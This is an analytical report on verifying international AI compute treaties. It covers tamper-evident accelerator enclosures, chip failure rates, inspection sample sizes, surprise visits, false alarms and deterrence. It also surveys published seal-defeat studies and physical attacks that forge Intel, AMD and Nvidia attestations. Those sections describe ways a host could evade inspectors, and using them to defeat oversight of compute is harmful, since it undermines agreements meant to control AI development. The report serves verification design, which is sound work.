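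If the cooling plate is inside the enclosure, its heat has to leave through the wall. For an air-cooled machine, the wall needs openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering them with metallised foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. In liquid-cooled racks such as the NVL72, the pipes can pass through the wall behind a similar porous barrier, or the liquid can circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger at the wall. A closed loop needs fewer openings, but a leak or failed pump inside it is another reason to break the seal.

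Every cable that crosses the boundary also needs a gap in the mesh or metal case. An enclosure around a single accelerator has to let through the very fast links to its neighbours, while one around an NVL72 rack keeps these links inside and needs openings only for power, cooling and the slower external network. Enclosing the whole rack is therefore more convenient for cabling, but a much smaller enclosure is better for repairs.

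### How often a sealed rack would fail

Meta's Llama 3 training run provides a rough hardware failure rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, reports that the run used 16,384 accelerators and had 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta traced 78% of these, or about 327, to hardware. Over the run's 54 days, that is 0.00037 hardware faults per chip per day. At that rate, 72 chips would have one fault every 38 days, or nearly ten a year.

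If faults are independent and the rate stays constant, the same figure gives the following for other boundaries:

| Sealed unit | Accelerators | Average time between hardware faults | Chance of a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single accelerator | 1 | 7.4 years | 87% |
| Tray | 4 | 1.9 years | 58% |
| Rack | 72 | 38 days | Below 0.01% |
| Whole Llama 3 cluster | 16,384 | 4 hours | Practically zero |

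Only some faults require opening the seal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) attributes 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to the GPUs, including their memory, which is in the same package as the processor and cannot be replaced separately. These faults would occur about every 50 days in a rack. A restart would clear some of them, but replacing a failed chip requires opening the enclosure. The other hardware faults involve parts such as servers and network equipment, and designers could place some of these outside the seal, as bank modules do with their batteries. The remaining 22% of interruptions were not hardware faults and would not normally require opening the enclosure.

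Other published rates vary widely. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 480 GPUs with hardware problems almost every week, which would mean about one every 47 days for 72 chips. *TrainMover* (2024) gives a much higher rate. Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before failing, which scales to a failure every 4.7 days for 72 chips. The comparable figure for the Llama run is 29 days, counting unexpected interruptions of every kind. ByteDance's more recent figures, from three months on 9,600 GPUs, mix hardware and software faults and give no usable rate for a rack. All of these clusters also differ from a sealed, liquid-cooled rack, so the estimate of ten faults a year could be several times too high or too low.

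One remedy is to seal spare accelerators into the rack and never open it. Petrie and Aarne compare this with solid-state drives, which contain spare memory to replace regions that wear out. If all seven of a rack's yearly GPU faults were permanent, it would need about 12 spares, or 17% more accelerators, to have a 96% chance of keeping 72 working for a year. A host could do without spares, but would lose about a tenth of the rack's capacity by the end of the year. Spares work better in an NVL72, whose central switches can route around a dead accelerator, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failure disrupts the paths between the others.

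Sealing each tray separately avoids most of the waste. Technicians could remove a failed tray with its seal intact, install a sealed replacement and keep the failed tray for the inspector. A site as large as Meta's would set aside up to six trays a day. If an inspector came once a month, up to about 180 trays would be waiting, or 4.4% of the total. The K2 team kept a similar reserve of four spare machines for every 60 in use, although it could repair broken machines at any time.

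### What host states and companies would pay

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. By these figures, a permanently sealed rack with 17% more accelerators would be acceptable only with high-level political support. Sealed trays with monthly inspections might just fit within 5%, before counting the cost of the enclosures. What is enclosed and how often it is inspected therefore affect the cost at least as much as the choice of sensor.

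They also affect how soon the system could be ready. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres could be ready to deploy within one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work to adapt known methods. The estimate does not cover an enclosure that disables chips when a state attacks it openly. A retrofitted enclosure is also easier to separate from the accelerator than a built-in one, and the inspector has to make sure that nobody tampered with the chip before the enclosure went on.

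Building protection into the accelerator gives better security and better access to data than retrofitting it, but takes longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but because the change would take years, any agreement in the next few years would have to rely on retrofits.

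### Enclosures and encryption in 2026

Companies are already developing part of this technology for commercial reasons. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every data connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. This removes one obstacle to using small enclosures, since data can now travel between protected chips without being readable on the cables. But encryption does not detect someone opening the rack, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

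Companies that want to protect their models from theft also have reason to pay for stronger hardware. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires racks that process the most sensitive models to have shielded enclosures, and to use accelerators that protect those models even under physical attack. The owner of such a rack wants the protection to work, unlike a host that intends to cheat on a treaty.

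Jonathan Happel's company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures specifically for AI accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues cite his work, but their source is the company's website rather than a technical study. In a recruitment notice, TamperSec describes a combination of sensor layers, networks of conductive tracks and shielding, and claims that its product prevents modifications to AI chips at the scale of nanometres. The notice gives no test results, but lists thermal stress among the conditions that the company's engineers will have to test.

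## The argument that occasional inspections make tamper-evidence enough

Nobody can yet guarantee that an enclosure around an accelerator will keep a state out. An agreement might still work if inspectors could detect afterwards that the host had tampered with its chips. CNAS thinks this could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Petrie and Aarne reach the same conclusion for checking how a host has used its chips, because a host could not tamper with many devices undetected. They make an exception for promises about future use. A host could disable the monitoring device and then break such a promise, and finding evidence of tampering later would not undo the breach.

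Ansari gives the fullest version of the argument, in which the protection needed depends on the attacker. Companies that want to avoid reporting rules would mostly attack firmware and software. Well-funded non-state groups could also physically attack a few chips. States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter individual circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Protection should therefore make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, while a state's tampering need only leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

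These are not three independent endorsements. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the flexHEG study, and Ansari cites the CNAS report when comparing tamper-evidence with the IAEA's nuclear inspections. The argument itself rests on seven premises:

1. A useful violation needs many chips.
2. Tampering leaves marks.
3. Inspectors can reach a random sample of the chips.
4. They recognise the marks.
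5. They arrive before the harm is irreversible.
6. Detection costs the host something.
7. The host wants to stay undetected.

### How many chips inspectors must examine

Suppose the host has tampered with a share *f* of its chips, and an inspector who examines a tampered chip has a chance *d* of recognising the tampering. A chip drawn at random then exposes the host with probability *fd*. If the inspector draws *n* chips, the chance that none of them exposes the host is (1 − *fd*)^*n*, so the chance of catching it is

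1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*.

If inspectors examine 50 of a host's 100,000 chips and recognise half of the tampered chips they see, they have about a 92% chance of detecting the tampering when the host has tampered with 10,000 chips. If it has tampered with only 100, their chance is about 2.5%, and they would have to examine about 6,000 chips to raise it to 95%.

As a rule of thumb, 95% detection takes a sample of about 3/(*fd*). The table gives the exact numbers.

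| Share of chips tampered with | Sample if *d* = 1 | Sample if *d* = 0.5 | Sample if *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The total number of chips matters only through *f*. A violation that takes a fixed number of chips becomes harder to find as the host's stock grows, because those chips make up a smaller share of it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers a deliberately extreme case in which the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its full inventories of nuclear sites. But Baker leaves out *d*, in effect assuming that inspectors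 recognise every tampered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, they would have to examine twice as many chips.

Inspecting large samples also reduces the host's computing capacity. Baker estimates the loss by supposing that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 0.01% of its yearly capacity to a 50-chip inspection. It would lose 1.6% to a 6,000-chip inspection, and 6.6% to four of those a year. That is more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept under regulation.

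Inspectors might try to save effort by examining whole racks. About 84 racks of 72 chips each contain as many chips as the scattered sample of 6,000, but inspecting them can give much weaker assurance. The host could put its 100 tampered chips in two of the site's 1,389 racks, and the inspectors would then have a 12% chance of picking at least one of those two.

### How few chips a violation could use

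The smallest violation worth catching determines the sample. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculates the number of chips from the size of the training run. If a run takes *H* operations, each chip performs *a* operations a day and the run lasts *T* days, the host needs at least

*H* / (*aT*)

chips. A run of about 10^25 operations would take 314 H100s a year at full speed. In a stock of 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine 771 a year for a 90% chance of catching it. A run about 13 times larger would need around 4,000 chips for a year, and 60 examinations would be enough. In a stock of 10 million chips, the same two runs would require about 77,000 and 6,000 examinations a year.

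Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer in a training run reduces a host's risk of detection by less than 5%, because each chip is then exposed to more inspections. The chance of detection depends mainly on the number of chips multiplied by the time they spend on the run.

Shavit assumes that the chips' firmware saves fingerprints of the model at random moments, on average once every ten days, so a chip that has worked on a forbidden run for a month has a 95% chance of holding at least one. Inspectors look for either an incriminating record or signs that the host has tampered with the recording. In effect, *d* is 0.95. If it were 0.5, the number of examinations would rise from 771 to about 1,470.

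Shavit's method can also miss runs over the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit looks the same as one from a permitted run. It guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Negotiators could compensate by setting the monitored limit at half the amount they want to prohibit.

Several chip owners might also share one forbidden run, each using a small share of its chips. A government could order its companies to do this. Shavit suggests treating all the owners as one and sampling across them, which requires many more examinations but perhaps a manageable number of inspectors. For 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 examinations a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the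 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate does not allow for inspectors missing marks, and 10 million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022.

This argument applies to violations that need many chips. Inspecting a sample of chips gives almost no protection against violations that need only one compromised chip, such as the theft of a model.

### Tampering that inspectors cannot see

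Shavit expects most physical attacks to damage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. That is plausible for attacks that go through the packaging, but Petrie and Aarne also list several that don't. A host could exploit a flaw in the firmware or a gap in how the rule defines a forbidden job, or connect groups of chips that are supposed to be separate. It could also use a weakness that its own engineers planted during design or manufacture. Ansari considers such supply-chain attacks the more serious threat from states, because one weakness spreads through a whole production run. In all these cases the enclosure stays intact, so *d* is zero and a larger sample does not help. Tamper-evident enclosures narrow the host's options to attacks of this kind, which other checks must cover.

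Where there are marks, the formula treats every examination as a separate toss of a coin. This is reasonable if the quality of the host's work varies, so that some chips show marks and others don't. It is wrong if the host has a single method that the inspectors' equipment either always detects or always misses. If *d* is instead the chance that the equipment can detect the method at all, the chance of catching the host becomes

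*d* × [1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*].

If 10% of chips have been tampered with and inspectors examine a sample of 50, with a 50% chance of detecting tampering on each affected chip (*d* = 0.5), they have a 92% chance of finding at least one when each examination succeeds or fails independently. That chance falls to just under 50% if the inspection method detects the tampering either on every affected chip or on none. Examining 6,000 chips would still leave it at 50%.

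A state would aim for this situation by practising on spare devices until its own experts could no longer find any marks. Inspectors could respond by using several unrelated methods, so that the host has to defeat all of them. Ansari mentions cutting chips open to examine them in cross-section, which destroys the chip but is practical for a small part of a sample. Nobody can calculate *d* from an enclosure's design, so it has to be estimated from trials in which skilled attackers try to hide their tampering from inspectors.

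### Whether the host can keep chips out of the sample

A random sample is useful only if the host cannot influence which chips are in it. In Shavit's procedure, the inspector chooses serial numbers from a register and the host presents those chips. The inspector checks each serial number, reads the chip's records and looks for tampering with the recording mechanism. The inspection can take place in the data centre or at a neutral site. A host that does not want foreign inspectors in its buildings might prefer a neutral site, and could remove the storage drives before shipping the servers there.

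The register has to be complete, because inspectors can only sample chips that are listed in it. Nuclear inspectors learned this from experience. Baker recounts that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

Chips on the register can also go missing. Petrie and Aarne expect a host facing random inspections to limit its tampering to a few devices that it could plausibly report as "lost" or unavailable. But a large data centre could plausibly report many chips this way. At the rate of GPU faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 28 faults a day. If the host could write off every faulty chip without showing it to anyone, it could set aside 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, in about two and a half months.

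The simplest remedy is to treat a chip that the host cannot produce as if it showed marks of tampering. The host would then have to keep broken chips until an inspector had seen them. Baker adds that inspectors could watch the destruction of old chips, and that an agreement could require data centres to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it elsewhere. Without that minimum period, a host could always claim that the chips on the inspector's list had just left. Any allowance for genuine losses also lets a host hide that number of chips. If the agreement tolerates the loss of 0.1% of chips, a host with 100,000 can hide 100.

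In Shavit's scheme, refusing to produce a chip or to let the inspector in would count as evidence of guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

### Whether inspectors arrive in time

Finding signs of tampering may be no use if the forbidden model already exists. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want detection to be "reliable" and also "early", meaning before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage.

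If inspectors come at random times, on average *r* times a year, the chance of at least one visit within *t* years is

1 − exp(−*rt*).

Four visits a year give a 49% chance that at least one falls during a two-month violation. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 14 visits a year.

The IAEA had to answer the same question for nuclear material. Under the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, inspectors should detect a diversion within roughly the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into metal parts for a bomb. The goals were one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that can be used almost directly, three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and one year for materials that need further enrichment or time in a reactor. In the most dangerous case, a state starting with plutonium metal would need only seven to ten days, so it could finish well before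 the one-month deadline. The 2022 edition describes plans and targets tailored to each state.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is the length of a training run. The Llama 3 and DeepSeek runs took 54 and 56 days, which would suggest a goal of at most two months. But a host can shorten a run by using more chips. Suppose a host with 100,000 chips secretly repeats the DeepSeek run, which took about 115,000 chip-days. Inspectors make four random visits a year, examine 50 chips each time and recognise half of the tampered ones. If there are *r* visits a year and each catches the host with probability *q*, the chance of detection within *t* years is 1 − exp(−*rqt*). The table assumes that the marks are permanent and that the work divides perfectly among any number of chips.

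| Chips tampered with | Length of the run | Chance that one visit catches the host | Chance of detection before the run ends | Chance of detection by a year after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 years | 2.5% | 27% | 34% |
| 2,048 | 56 days | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 11 days | 92% | 11% | 98% |

A host that uses many chips would probably finish its model before anyone noticed, but it would almost certainly be exposed within a year. Inspectors would have to come about 79 times a year, or roughly every five days, to have a 90% chance of interrupting the 11-day run, and inspections that frequent are no longer occasional. These figures somewhat understate the inspectors' chances, because tampering with 10,000 chips would itself take time and would leave marks from the first day.

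Occasional inspections are therefore much better at exposing large violations than at stopping them. This is a serious limitation because, as Shavit notes, a host that has trained a forbidden model can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect, because nuclear material can't be copied.

### Announced and surprise visits

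The calculations above assume that the host does not know when inspectors will come. If they always come on the first day of a quarter, the host can start either the 11-day or the 56-day run on the second day and finish before they return. Inspectors then have no chance of interrupting the run and can detect it only from permanent marks.

Advance notice also gives the host time to prepare. The IAEA glossary lists several ways to conceal a diversion, including borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies. Serial numbers and seals that nobody can copy make both tricks harder with chips than with uranium. A host could still move tampered chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, so Baker suggests that inspectors check anything leaving a room they have not yet inspected. Baker also recommends that inspections often happen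 at short notice and at random times. The host should not learn which serial numbers the inspectors will check until it is too late to move or replace the chips.

One drawback of random timing is that it sets no maximum wait between visits. With an average of four visits a year, there is a 2% chance of going a whole year without one. A few fixed visits would limit the wait, and surprise visits between them would keep the host from planning around the calendar. The IAEA already uses short-notice random inspections, but only where conditions in the state allow them.

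### False alarms

Inspectors will also find marks left by repairs, heat or ordinary wear on chips that nobody has tampered with. If 1% of untouched chips show suspicious marks, a sample of 50 untouched chips has a 39% chance of containing at least one marked chip. A sample of 6,000 would contain about 60.

This problem is much worse when the violation is small. If the host has tampered with 0.1% of its chips, a sample of 6,000 contains about six of them, and inspectors who recognise half would find three. Without further tests, they could not tell these three from the 60 innocent chips that also failed. If they sent all 63 for a second, independent examination of the same accuracy, an average of 1.5 tampered chips and 0.6 innocent ones would fail both. The inspectors' chance of catching the host would drop from 95% to 78%, and they would still have a 45% chance of flagging at least one innocent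 chip.

The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of 5% or less for its material accounts. Meeting that standard over a whole inspection would require a false-alarm rate per chip of no more than about one in 1,000 for a sample of 50 chips, and about one in 117,000 for a sample of 6,000. Few methods of visual inspection are likely to be that accurate. The agency partly addresses this problem by listing a lost or damaged seal as a possible "anomaly", a condition that might result from cheating, and trying to resolve anomalies before it draws a conclusion.

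The pre-agreed investigation steps described earlier would do the same for an AI agreement. The host has a reason to accept them, since honest hosts would face most of the false accusations. But each step takes time, and a host with a two-month run in progress would benefit from every week spent arguing about whether a scratch is a sign of tampering.

### Whether detection deters the host

Since occasional inspections are more likely to expose a violation than to stop it, the argument depends heavily on what happens after exposure. The earlier condition for deterrence, *p* × *C* > *G*, leaves out the money and effort that tampering itself takes. If that cost is *K*, cheating is a bad bet when

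*pC* + *K* > *G*.

Ansari's distinction between companies and states as attackers applies to this condition. Stronger hardware may deter a company by raising *K* until evasion costs more than it saves. A state that believes the model is important enough can afford almost any *K*, so deterrence has to come from *pC*.

If *K* is ignored, the last column of the table above shows how large the penalty would have to be. It must be slightly larger than the gain for the 10,000-chip run, about 1.2 times the gain for the 2,048-chip run, and three times the gain for the 100-chip run. The slow run therefore looks like the best choice for a host that fears exposure, but its model would be three years old before anyone could use it, and probably worth much less in a field that changes this quickly. This gives some support to the premise that a useful violation needs many chips.

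These figures assume that the host keeps its model after being caught. If early detection always ended the run, somewhat smaller penalties would be enough, about 0.9 times the gain for the two faster runs and 2.2 times for the slow one. But the inspectors cannot switch off machines in the host's building, so the host might continue the run.

Even a low chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. The IAEA glossary gives 90% as the agency's "high" detection probability for material accounts and 20% as its "low" one. At 90%, a penalty just over 1.1 times the gain from cheating is enough, and at 20% it has to be more than five times the gain. The penalty the host expects also depends on whether the other side would act. If the host thinks there is only an even chance that a rival government would respond to a disputed finding, the penalty has to be twice as large.

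Other sources of information can raise *p* more cheaply than larger samples. Baker combines random tampering inspections with video surveillance and human informants, and Wasil and colleagues recommend overlapping methods because none is foolproof. Suppose cameras and informants each had a 30% chance of exposing the 100-chip run, independently of the inspections and of each other. The chance of detection would rise from 34% to about 67%, and the necessary penalty would fall from three times the gain to about one and a half times. This calculation is optimistic if a host that can fool the inspectors is also good at fooling cameras and silencing informants.

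No value of *p* matters to a host that has stopped caring whether anyone finds out.

### When the argument holds

For a cap on very large training runs, the argument is reasonably strong. It is weak for limits on small runs, and for any agreement whose main purpose is to stop a forbidden model from coming into existence. An agreement that relies on tamper-evidence and occasional inspections should meet the following conditions:

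- The smallest violation that matters takes at least about 1% of the host's chips for several weeks. Below that, the inspectors need samples of thousands, and false alarms may outnumber real findings.
- The register is complete, the inspectors choose the chips, and a missing chip counts against the host.
- In trials, inspectors have recognised tampering by methods they had not seen before, and have rarely flagged untouched chips.
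- The marks last until an inspector sees them, even if that takes a year.
- Some visits come without warning. If the aim is to interrupt violations as well as expose them, visits have to be frequent compared with the shortest run the host could manage.
- Other checks cover firmware flaws, planted weaknesses and hidden connections, which leave the enclosure intact.
- The other side can live with finding out late, and the host expects it to impose a penalty larger than *G*/*p*.
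- The host still wants to appear compliant.

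## How seals and secure hardware have fared in tests

The case for occasional inspections depends on *d*, the chance that an inspector who examines a tampered device will recognise the tampering. Most public evidence about *d* comes from equipment much simpler than a sealed accelerator, such as the seals on cargo, medicines and nuclear material. More recent tests have examined the processors that sign attestations, and a few have examined enclosures.

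### The Los Alamos seal studies

A team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent more than a decade trying to defeat seals. Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without an inspector noticing.

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, an early paper from the laboratory, reported defeats of all 79 designs it covered. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported the same result for 198 designs and 289 attacks. By 2006, when Johnston published *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, the team had defeated all 244 designs it had studied intensively, from plastic straps and wire loops to battery-powered seals with optical fibres. Half served high-security purposes, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting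 nuclear material.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Time to devise it | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack on the same kind of seal | 5 cents | 62 cents |

The attack times are for a well-practised person working alone with simple tools. Learning to carry out an attack proficiently often took much longer than devising it. The most resistant design took about half an hour to defeat. Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the attack time.

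A defeated seal may still carry marks that a better inspection would find. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, grade each attack by the most careful inspection in which it would go undetected. Attacks with the lowest grade go undetected only in the usual inspection. Those with the second grade also go undetected in an unusually careful inspection of the seal's exterior, and those with the third in an equally careful inspection of both exterior and interior. Attacks with the highest grade would go undetected even in forensic analysis with the best available equipment. About 15% of the 289 attacks received the highest grade because the team could not identify any technology that would reveal them.

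A thorough enough examination might therefore expose the other 85%. Inspectors who check 50 accelerators on a visit could send 50 seals to a laboratory, which would be impractical for a port handling thousands of containers. But a state would look for attacks like the undetectable 15%, for which *d* is zero.

Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, found simple and cheap countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, more demanding ones for another 27%, and none for the remaining 13%. The countermeasures more often involved changing how people install and inspect a seal than changing the seal itself.

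### Inspectors' training and procedures

These studies provide much more evidence about what attackers can do than about what inspectors can detect. Johnston and Garcia report that sponsors usually settle for a demonstration and are rarely willing to pay for rigorous blind trials, in which inspectors do not know which seals someone has attacked.

Johnston describes two small trials with discouraging results. At a conference on security seals, 72 specialists in tamper detection examined food and medicine packages, some of which an undergraduate had tampered with. The specialists did no better than chance. In the other trial, volunteers tried to tell genuine impressions of clay seals from forgeries and were wrong almost a third of the time. They called far too many impressions fake, although they knew that only a small minority were.

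A value of *d* therefore means little without a false-alarm rate. An inspector who flags chips by coin toss will catch half of the tampered ones, for a *d* of 0.5, but will also flag half of the untouched ones.

The clay forgeries were on average 7.5 to 9.5% smaller than the originals, which a side-by-side comparison could have revealed. But modern inspectors rarely receive a genuine seal for comparison. Johnston wants them to learn the weaknesses of the particular seal they are checking and look for the most likely attacks. This takes extensive practice, including with samples of attacked seals, and few users will pay for it even in high-security work. Inspectors of electronic seals also tend to trust the electronic reader even when the seal is obviously damaged. Johnston thinks a modest seal used very carefully can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly.

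An AI agreement could meet much of this standard. Shavit estimates that a worldwide stock of 10 million chips would require 232 inspectors. That workforce would be small enough to train intensively, and inspectors could practise on the one or two kinds of seal that the agreement allows.

*Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) describes a further difficulty that arises under treaties. A host may forbid inspectors to touch its equipment, in which case its own staff fit and remove the seals while the inspectors watch. Few seal designers have planned for an installer who wants the seal to fail. The paper's remedies include letting the inspectors keep the used parts.

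The Los Alamos team also blames the basic design of seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve the marks of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide them. The team built prototypes that hold a secret from installation and erase it when they detect tampering. The inspector checks that the secret is still there, and a forger does not know what it should be. One prototype used $8 of parts and displayed a two-letter code that an intruder would have one chance in 169 of guessing.

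Security modules that erase their keys and covers that generate a key work on the same principle. But Johnston's account of the prototypes describes no attempts to defeat them, and Johnston and Garcia warn that people who test their own products typically find few faults.

### The IAEA's new seal

The IAEA used versions of the same copper and brass seal for more than 50 years. To check it fully, inspectors had to cut its wire and take the seal back to Vienna. The replacement is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and inspectors can verify it on site. Wagman explains in *Small device, big effect* that the inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching the seal and compares them with new photographs at a later visit. By October 2022, the agency had produced the new seal for pilot use and planned to deploy it more widely from 2023. It intends to replace all the old seals eventually.

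Checking on site gives an immediate result, which matters if a forbidden training run could finish in weeks. The photographs also give every inspector the reference that Johnston found missing elsewhere. However, the check depends on a camera and software, so inspectors could again trust the reader more than their own eyes. Wagman mentions trials of the prototypes in extreme conditions but reports no results from attempts to defeat them. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes balancing security with cost and ease of use.

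The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. If each four-chip tray had one seal, the same number of checks would cover every tray once a year in fewer than seven clusters the size of the one that trained Llama 3.

### Secure processors in an attacker's hands

An inspector who relies on attestation has to trust the processor that signs the statements. Intel and AMD sell server processors with protected areas that encrypt their memory, which should prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering the work inside. Nvidia offers a similar feature, confidential computing, for its GPUs. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these protections.

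| Attack | Systems affected | Cost of equipment | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestations are genuine |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Protected memory is private and unaltered |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory; Nvidia's confidential computing indirectly | Under $1,000 | Protected data are private and attestations are genuine |

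SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap used second-hand electronics to obtain the key that signs attestations. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven, someone with brief access, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out that attack without leaving a trace.

The TEE.fail attack matters most to a treaty because it affects newer machines and AI workloads. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 and consider it within reach of hobbyists. According to a press account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes. It requires access to the motherboard and control of the operating system, both of which a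 host has.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's system rated as trusted, which let them sign any report they liked. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software with no protection, and presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. An inspector reading these reports from abroad would have found nothing wrong with the signatures.

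The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025), citing a paper it had published in 2021, said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption's protection and that it did not plan to list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. It also said that an optional mode on newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans to mitigate TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope.

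The weakness comes partly from a commercial choice. Chuang and colleagues explain that server processors use weaker memory encryption than Intel's earlier desktop processors, a change that raised the amount of memory that could be encrypted from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Future processors could restore the stronger encryption if designers find a way to make it work for that much memory. Intel has indicated that no update can fix existing processors.

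Some operators have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility before trusting its attestation. This works for a customer who trusts the cloud company, but under a treaty the inspected state runs the facility. The inspector therefore needs a barrier that prevents anyone from reaching the motherboard unnoticed. Until better processors arrive, an attestation from these machines is no more trustworthy than the enclosure around them.

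A strong enclosure does not by itself protect the secrets inside. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University used about $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from the IBM 4758, the first module to reach level 4. They exploited a flaw in the IBM software that banks ran inside the module, so an inspector examining the case would have found no damage. IBM later released a corrected version of the software.

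Game consoles provide a longer test, because millions of people have them at home and some want to break their restrictions. Harrison and colleagues recount how hobbyists repeatedly took control of Microsoft's original Xbox and Xbox 360, mostly by exploiting design and implementation mistakes that Microsoft corrected in later versions. When they published their survey in 2025, they knew of no successful circuit-board attack on the next console, the Xbox One.

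Careful design can therefore protect a device from determined amateurs who own it. But Microsoft achieved this only after more than a decade of public attacks on its consoles, and a monitoring device built quickly for a treaty would not have been tested for that long. Microsoft also chose not to plan for attacks on the inside of the chip, because they cost more than several video games. A government could not assume that this expense would deter a rival's laboratories.

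### Experiments on enclosures and circuit boards

An inspector would want to know how often an enclosure detects tampering and how often it raises a false alarm. Published experiments provide only partial data on either.

In a ten-day trial, Staat and colleagues' radio prototype detected thin metal needles in a running server. This is good evidence that the method works, but ten days is too short to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the trial produced none, the true rate could be as high as one every 3.3 days, at 95% confidence. To show that an enclosure raises at most one false alarm a century, testers would need about 300 enclosure-years without a false alarm, such as 300 sealed servers each running for a year.

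For covers that generate a key, Garb and colleagues calculated how hard the key is to guess once someone has damaged the cover. Only trials could establish how often a skilled team could get through the cover without disturbing the key.

False alarms are easier to test on a cover than on a radio system, because testers can restart the device as often as they like. Three million starts without an error would support, at 95% confidence, the designers' target of one wrong key in a million. At 50 milliseconds each, the measurements alone would take about 42 hours. But the result would apply only to one cover at one temperature, and the covers in a data centre would differ from one another and age for years in hot racks.

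Inspectors could also examine the circuit boards themselves. Harrison and colleagues describe methods that measure electrical properties, such as how a signal reflects along a track, and methods that use camera or X-ray images. Both kinds usually compare the board with a trusted sample or an earlier measurement of the same board. A trusted sample can expose changes made before the first inspection, but is often hard to obtain. If inspectors have only an earlier measurement, they would miss any changes the host made before that measurement. Detecting changes inside a chip requires other kinds of imaging.

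Harrison and colleagues could not give a general detection rate for these methods. They found few studies that measure how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and no comprehensive study of the variation caused by manufacturing or the environment. Researchers mostly try each method on their own set of alterations, so nobody can compare the results. Harrison and colleagues hope future studies will report the likelihood of detecting a particular attack, which an inspector needs to choose a sample size.

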